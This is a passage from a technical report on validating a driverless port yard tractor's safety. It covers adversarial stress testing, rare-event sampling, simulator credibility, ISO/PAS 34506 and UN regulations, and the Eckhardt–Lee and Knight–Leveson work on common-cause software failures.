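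The 18% is a poor estimate of how often aircraft would nearly collide in service, because the starting positions already made a near-collision likely and the adversary then chose unfavourable manoeuvres. Lee and colleagues also quote results from ordinary sampling. Across nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000, compared with about 2.2 for the older system, TCAS.

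Ordinary sampling is a poor way to find such rare failures when computing time is limited. When Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same computing time on a laptop, ordinary sampling found no near-collisions from 100 starting positions, while the adversary found more as the time increased. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) adapted the adversarial method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. The adapted method found more failures than the baseline methods, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

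Lee and colleagues then ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS. They rewarded the adversary when a near-collision occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions, and 28 of these 27,000 runs contained a near-collision with ACAS X alone. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 with TCAS alone. The 28 came from only ten starting positions and the 39 from 22, so many were probably variations on the same encounter. Whenever the port retrains the planner, it could use this method to look for encounters that the old version handled and the new one does not.

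### Optimisation and learned traffic

A simpler kind of search treats each run as a single calculation. Testers supply a complete sequence of disturbances, the simulator returns a score for how safe the run was, and an optimisation program changes the sequence to lower the score. Evolutionary algorithms, for example, combine and mutate the lowest-scoring sequences. Corso and colleagues observe that these methods require very little of the simulator, but that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step sequences and 10²⁰ possible twenty-step sequences.

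The score can be the miss distance, or a measure of how well the run satisfied a written rule. Suppose the rule limits the tractor to 0.5 m/s whenever a person is within 2 m. At each moment the margin is the larger of *d* − 2 and 0.5 − *v*, where *d* is the distance to the person in metres and *v* is the tractor's speed in metres per second. The score is the lowest margin during the run, and a negative score means the tractor broke the rule. Passing a person at 3 m and 4 m/s gives a margin of 1, while passing her at 1.5 m and 2 m/s gives −0.5. The margin compares metres with metres per second, and Corso and colleagues warn that whichever quantity has the larger values can dominate the search.

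Searching through camera images is much harder, because each image contains millions of pixels. Corso and colleagues describe a way to reduce the work. Testers run the search twice, replacing the learned perception first with a version that never makes a mistake and then with one that performs as badly as possible. If a person steps out 3 m in front of a tractor travelling at 6 m/s, even perfect perception can't prevent the collision, because the tractor needs 9 m to stop. If the person stays behind a fence, even the worst perception does no harm. Perception affects the outcome only in scenes that are safe with the perfect version and unsafe with the bad one, so testers can concentrate their image tests on those.

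A search that controls other people or vehicles may make them behave absurdly. To prevent this, developers can penalise behaviour that breaks traffic laws, or train simulated drivers on recordings of real traffic and let them depart from normal driving only occasionally. Feng and colleagues took the second approach in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Because most moments in normal driving involve no danger, they trained the simulated drivers only on the critical ones. They tested a real automated car on physical tracks among simulated vehicles, and reported that they could evaluate it 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary driving. They also corrected for the added danger, so they could estimate the car's crash rate in normal driving as well as collect examples of crashes.

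Generative models can produce whole scenes, not just the behaviour of other drivers. A model trained on recordings of the yard could generate new arrangements of containers, people and lighting without anyone writing them by hand, and a search could steer it towards scenes in which the tractor fails. But if the recordings contain no one lying beside a trailer, the model may never produce such a scene. It may also produce some scenes more or less often than they occur in the yard, which would distort any failure rate that testers calculate from its output.

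### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

The plainest way to estimate a failure probability is crude Monte Carlo sampling, in which testers draw disturbances at their real frequencies and count the failures. If *I*(*x*) is 1 when the disturbances *x* lead to a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *N* runs is:

*p̂* = (1/*N*) × Σ *I*(*xᵢ*)

The fraction of *N* independent, randomly sampled simulations that fail estimates the true failure probability *p* with a relative error of √((1 − *p*) ÷ (*Np*)). For a rare failure this is close to 1 ÷ √(*Np*), so it depends on the expected number of failures, *Np*. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures.

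Suppose the port tests the planner and the backup guard together, with the action guard switched off. By the budget's figures, the planner produces a dangerous plan in one encounter in a thousand and the backup guard misses one in a thousand of those, so one encounter in a million ends in a collision. To observe about 100 collisions, testers need about 10⁸ runs. If each run takes ten seconds, the full set takes about 32 years on one computer, or 12 days on a thousand.

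Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous disturbances more frequent and then correcting for the change. Testers draw the disturbances from a different distribution, *q*, and weight each failure by how much more or less likely its disturbances are in reality:

*p̂* = (1/*N*) × Σ [*p*(*xᵢ*) ÷ *q*(*xᵢ*)] × *I*(*xᵢ*)

In this formula, *p*(*x*) is the real probability of the disturbances. Suppose someone steps out from between the stacks in one encounter in a thousand, and the tractor hits one in a thousand of these people and never hits anyone else. If testers made someone step out in half of 200,000 runs, the tractor would hit about 100 of those 100,000 people. Each collision has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 ÷ 200,000, which is again 10⁻⁶. The relative error is still about 10%, with 500 times fewer runs.

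Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more likely stages. The testers could define six stages by how close the tractor comes to a person: within 8 m, 5 m, 3 m, 2 m and 1 m, and finally contact. They begin with 1,000 ordinary runs. If 100 of them come within 8 m, the testers discard the rest, copy those 100 until they have 1,000 again, and alter the copies at random while keeping them within 8 m. They then count how many come within 5 m, and so on. If one run in ten passes each stage, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶, from 6,000 runs. The same number of crude Monte Carlo runs would have less than a 1% chance of producing a collision.

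Each stage adds (1 − 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, to the squared relative error. The six stages add up to 0.054, so the relative error is about 23%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total. These figures assume that the samples are independent, but copies of the same survivor resemble each other even after testers alter them, so the real error is usually larger. Testers can check this by repeating the procedure several times and comparing the estimates.

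### How a sampling distribution can hide a failure

Importance sampling can also give a precise estimate that is badly wrong. Suppose the tractor has a second weakness. One encounter in 10,000 involves someone lying beside a trailer, and the tractor hits 5% of these people. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the collision probability and brings the true total to 6 × 10⁻⁶.

The testers don't know about this weakness. They chose their distribution to produce more people stepping out, and it includes someone lying down in only one run in ten million. There is a 98% chance that no one lying down appears in 200,000 runs. The testers would then report a collision probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10%, when the true figure is six times as high.

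Importance sampling would still give the right answer on average over many repetitions, even though almost every individual estimate would be wrong. Occasionally a person lying down would appear, and if the tractor hit her, that one collision would have a weight of 10⁻⁴ ÷ 10⁻⁷, or 1,000. It would raise the estimate from 10⁻⁶ to about 5 × 10⁻³. Corso and colleagues recommend looking for large weights as a sign of a poor distribution, but in this example the large weight would usually not appear.

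Testers can partly guard against this by drawing half of their runs from the real distribution. In 100,000 such runs, about ten people would be lying down, and the tractor would have a 40% chance of hitting at least one of them. That is better than almost no chance, but testers would still miss the weakness more often than not. This method also doesn't help them find failures in a situation they left out of the model, because both distributions would give it a probability of zero.

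A better remedy is to search widely for different kinds of failure before choosing the distribution. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, follows this order. Its method first finds the region where failures are likely, then concentrates tests there, and finally calculates a statistical limit on the failure probability. DNV warns that conditions that look safe can contain small pockets of failure, so the limit has to allow for failures outside the region the search found.

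In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino propose that testers can also train an adversary and use its behaviour to choose the samples. They are concerned that the usual ways of speeding up tests introduce experts' biases. An adversary doesn't share the engineers' assumptions about which situations are dangerous, but if it has learned only to make people step out, its samples will also miss other dangerous situations.

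Testers can also use failures from earlier versions of the planner, which fail more often and may fail in similar ways. Corso and colleagues describe training a model on those failures to predict which disturbances are dangerous for the current version. This would suit the port's planner, which is retrained often. The model could still miss a weakness that the latest training introduced, so the port should keep some ordinary runs and repeat the wide search for each version.

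### Measuring how much the tests cover

No search can try everything, so testers need a way to decide when to stop. They can stop once the estimated failure probability is below the target with enough confidence. They can also measure how well the tests cover the range of possible conditions. Dispersion is the radius of the largest region that contains no tests. Star discrepancy measures how unevenly the tests are spread. If 60% of the tests fall in a region that makes up 25% of the possible conditions, the discrepancy for that region is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. The star discrepancy is the largest such value for any region.

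Both measures become impractical as the number of conditions grows. Testing every combination of ten values per condition takes 100 runs for two conditions, such as rain and walking speed, but 10⁸ runs for eight. Testers can instead measure what fraction of the situations the simulator can reach their tests have covered. They often don't know how many it can reach, so Corso and colleagues describe a rule for stopping when further tests add little coverage. However, this rule could stop a stalled search just before it would have found something new.

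Covering every listed condition doesn't show that the list is complete. The port's tests could cover every listed combination without including anyone lying down. Concentrating tests in one range can also be more useful than spreading them evenly. The tractor's behaviour changes most near its trigger distance, so a hundred extra tests between 9 and 11 m may reveal more than a hundred between 40 and 60 m.

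*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports discussions at a 2024 seminar of safety engineers, who found coverage hard to define for systems that keep changing and operate in open surroundings. They also noted that automated driving has no standard set of scenarios for judging completeness. The port's task is easier because its yard is fenced, so it can compare its scenarios with recordings of every lane. The seminar participants wanted tests to measure the severity of failures as well as count them. A pass/fail count would treat a tractor that touches someone at 0.2 m/s the same as one that hits someone at 6 m/s.

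### Testing the planner, the guards and the whole

The port could test the complete tractor and count collisions, but the risk budget suggests testing each part separately. The table gives the approximate number of crude Monte Carlo runs needed for a 10% relative error if each part performs exactly as the budget assumes.

| Test | What the testers do | Budgeted figure | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
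| Planner alone | Disconnect both guards and count dangerous plans | 10⁻³ per encounter | 100,000 encounters |
| Action guard alone | Feed it dangerous plans and faulty pictures of the yard | 10⁻¹ per demand | 900 demands |
| Backup guard alone | Place obstacles in its path, with faults in its sensing and brakes | 10⁻³ per demand | 100,000 demands |
| Complete tractor | Leave everything connected and count collisions | 10⁻⁷ per encounter | 1 billion encounters |

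The separate tests need about 200,000 runs, compared with a billion for the complete tractor. In the planner's test, a failure is a plan that would have led to a collision or a near miss. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) likewise allows an adversary to search for near misses. The simulator has everyone's true position, so it can identify a dangerous plan even when the tractor's perception has missed the person.

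Testers need to inject faults because a good planner places too few demands on the guards. In 100,000 encounters, the planner would produce about 100 dangerous plans, and the action guard would miss about ten. Those ten would be the only natural demands on the backup guard, which needs 100,000. To create more, testers can delay the scanner's data by 0.3 seconds, halve the braking or hide part of a person behind a trailer. They can also make many small variations of the ten natural cases.

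Testers have to inject the same faults that the guard would meet in operation. If they gave the action guard dangerous plans but an accurate picture of the yard, it would veto nearly all of them, and its pfd would appear to be well below 10⁻¹. They should therefore corrupt the picture that the guard shares with the planner by removing people, moving them by a metre and freezing them for half a second. They also need to know how often each error occurs, because the pfd depends on the mix of errors. The planner's own test can supply these frequencies, although retraining the planner may change them.

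Testing the parts separately can't show how they affect each other. For example, the planner might respond to each veto from the action guard by proposing a slightly different dangerous plan until one gets through. Tests of the complete tractor can reveal such interactions, and an adversary is well suited to finding them. These tests also show which dangerous plans get past both guards, which helps check the budget's assumption that the guards fail independently. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise developers not to assume independence and to base any allowance for related failures on experimental data where possible. They also recommend stating and justifying the role of each kind of simulation.

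If the port tested only the complete tractor, it would not learn how often the guards had prevented a collision. Suppose retraining makes the planner ten times worse, producing a dangerous plan in one encounter in a hundred. In 100,000 encounters, the old planner would produce about 100 dangerous plans and the new one about 1,000. With both guards working, the expected number of collisions would rise only from 0.01 to 0.1. Both tests would therefore most likely end without a collision, even though the tractor with the new planner would exceed its risk budget tenfold.

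Counting the guards' interventions helps, but it does not give the number of demands, because some interventions are false trips and a guard can miss a demand without a collision if the person happens to step aside. An intervention also changes what happens next, so testers can't tell whether the planner would have braked in time without it. They can find out by replaying the run from the same seeds with the guards switched off. If the tractor then hits someone, the demand was real. The same comparison can reveal harm that the guards cause, if the tractor has a collision only with the guards on.

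## Showing that the simulator can be trusted

The port's failure rates come from a simulated yard, and extra runs can't correct an error in the simulator. Suppose the simulated tractor brakes as well on wet surfaces as on dry ones, but the real tractor can't stop in time in the wet with its trigger at 10 m. If the yard is wet for one hour in twenty, the backup guard's true pfd is about 0.05. A billion simulated demands could still give an estimate of 0.001, with a relative sampling error of only 0.1%.

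That 0.1% is sampling error, which comes from chance and shrinks as testers add runs. The braking error is the same in every run, so it never averages out. Testers can find it only by comparing the simulator with the real tractor.

Small errors can also add up. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not yet accurate enough to fully replace real driving, and that even minor inaccuracies can change the results significantly. Suppose the real tractor brakes at 2.8 m/s² instead of 3, and its delay is 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5. Either error alone would use only part of the trigger distance's 1 m margin, but together they use all of it, and the tractor is still moving at about 0.4 m/s when it reaches the person.

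### Stating the use and the limits

Simulator credibility is the extent to which simulated results can justifiably stand in for real ones for a stated purpose. The port might state its purpose this way: "To estimate how often version 4 of the planner produces a dangerous plan when it meets one person on foot, at up to 6 m/s, in dry and wet weather." A simulator good enough for this may be useless for testing the backup guard, because the guard's half-second delay depends on scanner sweeps and brake pressure, which the planner's test needs to model only roughly.

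The port then lists the conditions in which it has checked the simulator, and what the simulator leaves out.

| Part | Conditions checked | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor | Up to 6 m/s, dry and wet concrete, empty and full trailers | No ice or worn tyres |
| Sensors | Daylight, dusk and moderate rain | No dirt on the lens, no glare from puddles |
| People | One person, standing or walking | No groups, nobody lying down |

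Simulator suppliers can provide part of this list. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London says his employer, the simulation company rFpro, records the tests it has run on each element of its simulator, the range over which the results hold, and the known limitations. The port still has to check its own tractor and yard, which the supplier has never seen.

Adversarial search makes the list more important, because searching for failures tends to lead to extreme conditions, where engineers have checked the simulator least. A collision there may result from errors in the simulated physics, and a safe run there is also weak evidence. The port could have the simulator flag every run that leaves the checked conditions and exclude those runs from the failure rate.

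### Validating the tractor, the sensors and the people

The tractor is the easiest part to check. Engineers measure its stopping distance at several speeds, on several surfaces and with different loads, and compare the results with the simulator's predictions. They need to hold back some of the measurements when they tune the model. If they adjust the simulated brakes to match all the track data, the match is weak evidence that the simulator will be accurate for a load or surface they haven't tried.

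Sensors are harder, because a simulation can reproduce the weather correctly and still get its effect on a sensor wrong. Testers often describe simulated rain by its intensity in millimetres per hour, but rain of the same intensity can consist of many fine drops or fewer large ones, which scatter a laser differently. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) therefore recommends checking both whether the simulated rain is realistic and whether perception software responds to it as it does to real rain. The port could place a dark target 10 m from the scanner and compare how often the scanner detects it in real and simulated rain.

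*Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) reports the experience of industrial and academic partners who had spent three years comparing simulation with track tests. One participant said that only a sensor's supplier could develop a correct model of it, and another described these models as black boxes to everyone else. Suppliers are reluctant to reveal a sensor's limitations, which are the information a safety case most needs. The port could make disclosing them a condition of buying the scanner.

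Engineers can avoid modelling the sensors by replaying real recordings to the software. But a recording can't respond to the tractor's actions. If the planner brakes where the original driver did not, the recorded images no longer match what the tractor would see. Recordings can also go out of date when the port changes its cameras. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* finds that reusing old road data reduces the amount of new driving only where the test does not need data from the final hardware.

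The port needs to check the simulated people against yard recordings. Its importance-sampling example assumed that someone steps out from between the stacks in one encounter in a thousand. To measure that frequency to within 10%, the port would need about 100 such events, or 100,000 recorded encounters. At one encounter every ten hours, the fleet has only 10,000 a year, which would include about ten events, enough to measure the frequency to within about 30%. Recordings from before the driverless tractors arrived would add to the total, but they could understate the frequency, because people may step out more readily in front of a machine they expect to stop.

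### Comparing whole runs with reality

Even if each part passes its own test, the errors can combine, as they did with the brakes and the delay, so testers need to run complete scenarios both in simulation and on a track. The partners in Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad's study did this with a Volvo XC90 in five use cases to measure the gap between the two. Sensor failures left many test cases without complete results. The logs contained distortions that might have come from drift, weather or terrain, and some simulated and real data used different time steps. One participant said that the partners ran each scenario too few times to draw statistically significant conclusions.

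Timing errors can look like errors in the simulator. If the tractor's clock is 0.1 seconds out, a comparison at 6 m/s shows a 0.6 m disagreement even when the simulation is perfect. Real runs also differ from one another, so one participant suggested requiring simulated results to stay within statistical limits set by repeated real runs. The port should fix those limits before it compares the results. It should also limit how much the real runs may vary, because widely scattered results from careless track tests would make almost any simulator look acceptable.

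*VP-AutoTest* (2025) compares real road tests with tests on a platform that mixes physical and virtual elements. Traffic on the platform behaved broadly as it did on the road, but with more pronounced oscillations. The paper concludes that the differences are acceptable and the platform is validated. That may be fair for studying traffic flow, but an oscillation that barely affects the average can matter a great deal for a collision. If the simulated tractor's speed swung between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s while the real one held 6 m/s, their average speeds would agree. But the simulated tractor's stopping distance would vary between 7.8 and 10.3 m, while the real one's stayed at 9 m.

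A single figure for agreement can mislead in another way. Suppose the port runs 200 scenarios in simulation and then repeats them on a track with a dummy in place of the person.

| | Contact on the track | No contact on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Contact in simulation | 12 | 8 |
| No contact in simulation | 3 | 177 |

The simulator and the track agree in 189 scenarios, or 94.5%. The simulator missed three of the 15 real contacts, and those three matter most to the safety case, although it looks cautious overall because it produces 20 contacts. The engineers should find out why each miss occurred before they adjust the simulator, since all three might involve the same wet corner. They should also choose many scenarios close to the tractor's trigger distance, because adding 1,000 scenarios with a person 60 m away would raise the agreement to 99% without revealing anything new.

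The port can then allow for the remaining error when it calculates the failure rate. Suppose the real tractor stops on average 0.2 m closer to the dummy than the simulated one, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the real clearance will be more than 0.8 m shorter than the simulated one in about 2% of runs. The port could therefore count every simulated run with less than 0.8 m of clearance as a collision. Under the same distribution, an allowance of about 1.1 m would cover all but one run in a thousand. However, 30 or even 200 track runs are too few to show whether such large differences still follow the normal distribution. Without assuming a distribution, the port would need about 3,000 runs, all within the allowance, for 95% confidence that no more than one in a thousand exceeds it.

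### ISO/PAS 34506 and the UN's rules

Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad noted in 2025 that there was no universally accepted standard for evaluating simulation toolchains, meaning a simulator and the programs that feed it scenarios and process its results. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published ISO/PAS 34506:2026. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it is the first international standard for qualifying the virtual environments in which developers test automated vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less international consensus than a full ISO standard. Experts from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work.

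The standard qualifies a simulator at three levels. The examples in the last column are the port's own.

| Level | Subject | Evidence the port might supply |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How the simulation environment performs | Stopping distances and scanner detections compared with real ones |
| Development process | How people built it | Records of who made each model, from what data, and how they tested each change |
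| Usage | How people use it | Logs showing that testers kept to the checked conditions and used the right settings |

Good performance alone does not show that the simulator can be trusted. An update could change its tyre model the week after the port's track tests, and only a sound development process would catch this. The port could also misuse an accurate simulator, for instance by testing the planner in simulated dense fog that nobody has compared with real fog.

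Highways News reports that the standard can support evidence for approval under UN Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. The standard's principles also extend to ships and aircraft, so a port could reasonably apply them to a yard tractor. Wayve, a developer of driverless vehicles that contributed to the standard, hopes it will develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

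The UN's rules focus on what manufacturers must document. Under the draft of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 that London described before the vote in June 2026, manufacturers would have to state where each toolchain applies and list its limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They would also have to estimate numerical errors, review the results of validation tests and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum fidelity but required the simulator's quality to be proportionate to the risk. London suggests the drafters avoided a fixed accuracy threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends on how its users configure it, which makes toolchains very hard to compare. An industry group at the standards body ASAM is trying to develop common measures.

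On 10 June, a late proposal for the global technical regulation added a paragraph that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Separate documentation matters because a manufacturer may use one toolchain for braking and another for camera images, with quite different limits. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) is the corresponding paper for Regulation No. 185. Its summary lists changes to numbering, fallback and data recording, but no such paragraph. The adopted regulation is based on both that paper and the earlier draft (UNECE, 2026). Manufacturers should therefore check the adopted wording of both regulations instead of assuming that they match.

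The limits also affect the authorities' own checks. Before approving a vehicle, an assessor can choose scenarios to confirm the manufacturer's claims. Under a European Commission explanation from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests can be virtual but should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. If the simulator included only upright people and an assessor wanted to see how the tractor reacted to someone lying down, the port would have to stage the scenario on a track.

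The draft official guidance will discuss frameworks for judging simulator credibility but create no new obligations. The drafters plan to submit it for possible adoption in March 2027, after a revision in September 2026, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The rules may also change, since a Commission paper from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies testing and credibility provisions missing from the first versions.

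### The share of situations the simulator leaves out

Even a simulator that passes every comparison leaves some situations out. Let *u* be the share of real encounters that it doesn't model, *p* the failure probability it gives for the rest, and *h* the chance that an unmodelled encounter ends in a collision. The overall probability of a collision is:

(1 − *u*) × *p* + *u* × *h*

In the port's tests of the planner and backup guard together, simulation gave a collision probability of 10⁻⁶ per encounter. Suppose validation can show only that *u* is no more than 10⁻³. The port has no evidence about what happens in the unmodelled encounters, so it must assume the worst and set *h* to 1. It can then claim a collision probability of only 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³ × 1, or about 10⁻³. Reducing the simulated figure to 10⁻⁹ would make almost no difference.

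A value of *h* below 1 needs evidence from outside the simulator, even if most unmodelled encounters are harmless. For example, the tractor would very likely stop for someone carrying an umbrella, even if the simulator includes no such person. The backup guard could supply the evidence if track tests show that the guard also works in the kinds of situation that the simulator omits.

| Unmodelled share (*u*) | Chance of a collision in it (*h*) | Overall claim per encounter |
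|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1, with no other evidence | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻³ | 0.1, if the guard misses one in ten | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³, if the guard performs as budgeted | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1, with no other evidence | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The port can't assume that the guard's budgeted pfd applies here. If the simulator leaves out people lying down, and the guard's scanner misses them because its beam is at waist height, *h* may be close to 1 even with the guard fitted. Physical tests need to include the awkward postures, objects and lighting that the simulator handles worst. Even then, the port's target of 10⁻⁸ per hour is equivalent to 10⁻⁷ per encounter, so with *u* at 10⁻³ the layers together could miss no more than one unmodelled encounter in 10,000. That miss rate would use up the entire target.

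To estimate *u*, reviewers can check whether the simulator could have represented each recorded encounter. If they find no exceptions among 3,000 encounters, and future encounters will be like those, they can be 95% confident that *u* is below 10⁻³. The fleet would take about four months to record that many. If the reviewers found one exception, they would need about 4,700 encounters to support the same limit. Even with no exceptions, a limit of 10⁻⁶ would require about 3 million encounters, which the fleet would take about 300 years to record.

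The recordings should come from fixed cameras around the yard, because the tractor's own sensors may miss the same people in reality as they do in the tests. A sample of three thousand encounters may also miss a known danger. If one encounter in 10,000 involves someone lying beside a trailer, there is about a 74% chance that the sample includes none. The limit of 10⁻³ still allows for encounters this rare, so the port can't replace it with zero after a clean review.

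### Training and testing in the same simulator

Developers often train a planner in simulation because it can practise dangerous situations there without hurting anyone. If they test it in the same simulator, an error in the simulator can affect both training and testing and so stay hidden. Suppose everyone in the simulated yard wears a reflective jacket. The planner learns to recognise people by their jackets, and in tests it produces a dangerous plan in only one encounter in 2,000, half of what the budget allows. In the real yard, one person in 50 has no jacket, and the planner chooses a dangerous path in one in ten encounters with these people. The true rate is 0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 2.5 in a thousand, which is two and a half times the budget.

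Training and testing a planner with the same simulator errors is worse than testing an independently designed planner in a faulty simulator, because training selects behaviour that scores well. If the simulated tyres grip as well in the wet as in the dry, and the planner is rewarded for moving containers quickly, it will learn to brake late in the rain. Training thus tends to favour behaviour that relies on errors that make the task easier, and a test with the same errors will wrongly show that behaviour to be safe.

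The port could test the planner in a second simulator built by other people, with different models of tyres, sensors and pedestrians. If the planner does much better in the simulator where it trained, engineers should suspect that it has learned something peculiar to that simulator. But two suppliers may use the same library of human figures, and if every figure wears a jacket, the comparison won't show whether the planner depends on jackets. The port could also vary tyre grip, clothing and sensor noise widely during training so that the planner can't rely on one value, but this only helps with features that someone has thought to vary. Track tests and yard recordings not used in training remain the best check, and the port has to keep them out of later training too.

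The problem is harder to see when the simulator is a learned world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next sensor readings given the vehicle's actions. If the port trained both the planner and the world model on the same yard recordings, a gap in the recordings would affect both. The recordings would come mostly from careful drivers, so they would contain few examples of a tractor driving straight at someone, and in most of those the person probably got out of the way. The world model could then predict that people always step aside, and a planner that drove at people would pass its tests. To check for this, testers could stage near misses on a track with moving dummies that don't step aside, and compare the results with the world model's predictions.

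## Assessing common-cause failures

The port's budget reaches 10⁻⁸ per hour by multiplying three figures, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. Hardware designers have long checked for shared causes of failure. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Shared causes are often harder to spot in software and learned components.

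### Why separately built layers fail together

The tractor's planner and action guard use the same picture of the yard, and heavy rain can degrade both that picture and the backup guard's scanner. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used generated images to look for rare failures in vehicle perception and found that low-contrast images with fog or rain tended to cause missed detections.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software for combining sensor data often assumes that sensors degrade independently. That assumption is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera but the radar keeps measuring distances. It can be wrong when a software fault freezes or delays the data before it is combined, or when bad weather coincides with wear. For example, a slightly misaligned scanner might detect people reliably in dry weather but miss them in rain. Testing the effects of misalignment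 and rain separately would not reveal this problem.

Layers can also share a weakness without sharing any components, such as when both of the port's teams work from the same incomplete hazard list. Two suppliers may train separate pedestrian detectors on the same public dataset of daytime street scenes, and both detectors may then miss someone in dark overalls at dusk.

Even if the port removed every shared part, document and data set, its layers would still tend to fail on the same demands, because some situations are inherently difficult. For example, a mechanic crouching behind a trailer wheel in poor light is hard for a camera, a laser scanner or a human driver to see.

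### The Eckhardt–Lee result

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much this matters. They imagined the whole population of programs that different teams might write to one specification. For each demand *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it, so θ is low for easy demands and high for hard ones. If someone picks two programs at random, both fail on demand *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all demands, weighted by how often they occur, gives:

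P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between demands. Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities gives only the first term, (E[θ])². The variance is positive unless every demand is equally hard, so multiplication underestimates the risk in almost every real application, even if the two teams work separately.

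Suppose that 99% of demands are easy and 1% are hard, and that two channels, or redundant layers, fail as follows.

| Demands | Share | One channel fails | Both channels fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Hard | 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All | 100% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities gives (1.1 × 10⁻³)², or 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, as the probability that both fail on a demand. The true figure is about 80 times as high because, when the first channel fails, there is a 91% chance that the demand was a hard one, which raises the second channel's chance of failing from about 0.1% to 9%. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) gives the same explanation and describes a bound that does not assume independence.

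The example also shows that engineers can reduce joint failures more by improving the channels on hard demands than on easy ones. Halving each channel's failure probability on hard demands would cut the chance of a joint failure by three-quarters, while reducing it to a tenth on easy demands would hardly change that chance.

Eckhardt and Lee applied their result to programs that vote on each answer. They assumed that the average failure probability was 2 × 10⁻⁴ and that at most a tenth of programs would fail on any demand. Five programs would bring the system's failure probability below 10⁻⁹ if they failed independently, but 17 were needed when some demands were harder than others. They chose these difficulties for illustration, because almost no data existed.

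Two channels can also fail together less often than independence predicts if different demands are hard for each. The statisticians Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to cover this in 1989. In the example, suppose the 1% of demands that are hard for the first channel are easy for the second, and a separate 1% are hard only for the second. Both channels then fail on about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of demands, a sixth of the rate predicted by multiplying their individual failure rates. This is the best argument for giving the backup guard a different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner to back up a camera, because darkness is hard for the camera but not for the scanner.

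### The 1986 experiment and the dispute over it

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

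Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure probability was 0.0007. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 tests, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Others handled only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson do not blame either mistake on the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

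The overlap varied widely between pairs. Program 12 shared one failure with program 3, about what chance would produce, but it failed all 71 of the tests that program 7 failed. The three programs had the same specification and acceptance procedure, and program 12 came from a different university from the other two, so an assessor could not have told from how the students worked which pair to trust.

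Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent multi-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They said its programmers had followed a casual process with inadequate testing, and that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study, in which developers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

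Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were more reliable than any for which the critics had published failure rates. They also argued against counting identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs later also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. It used a development method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics took part.

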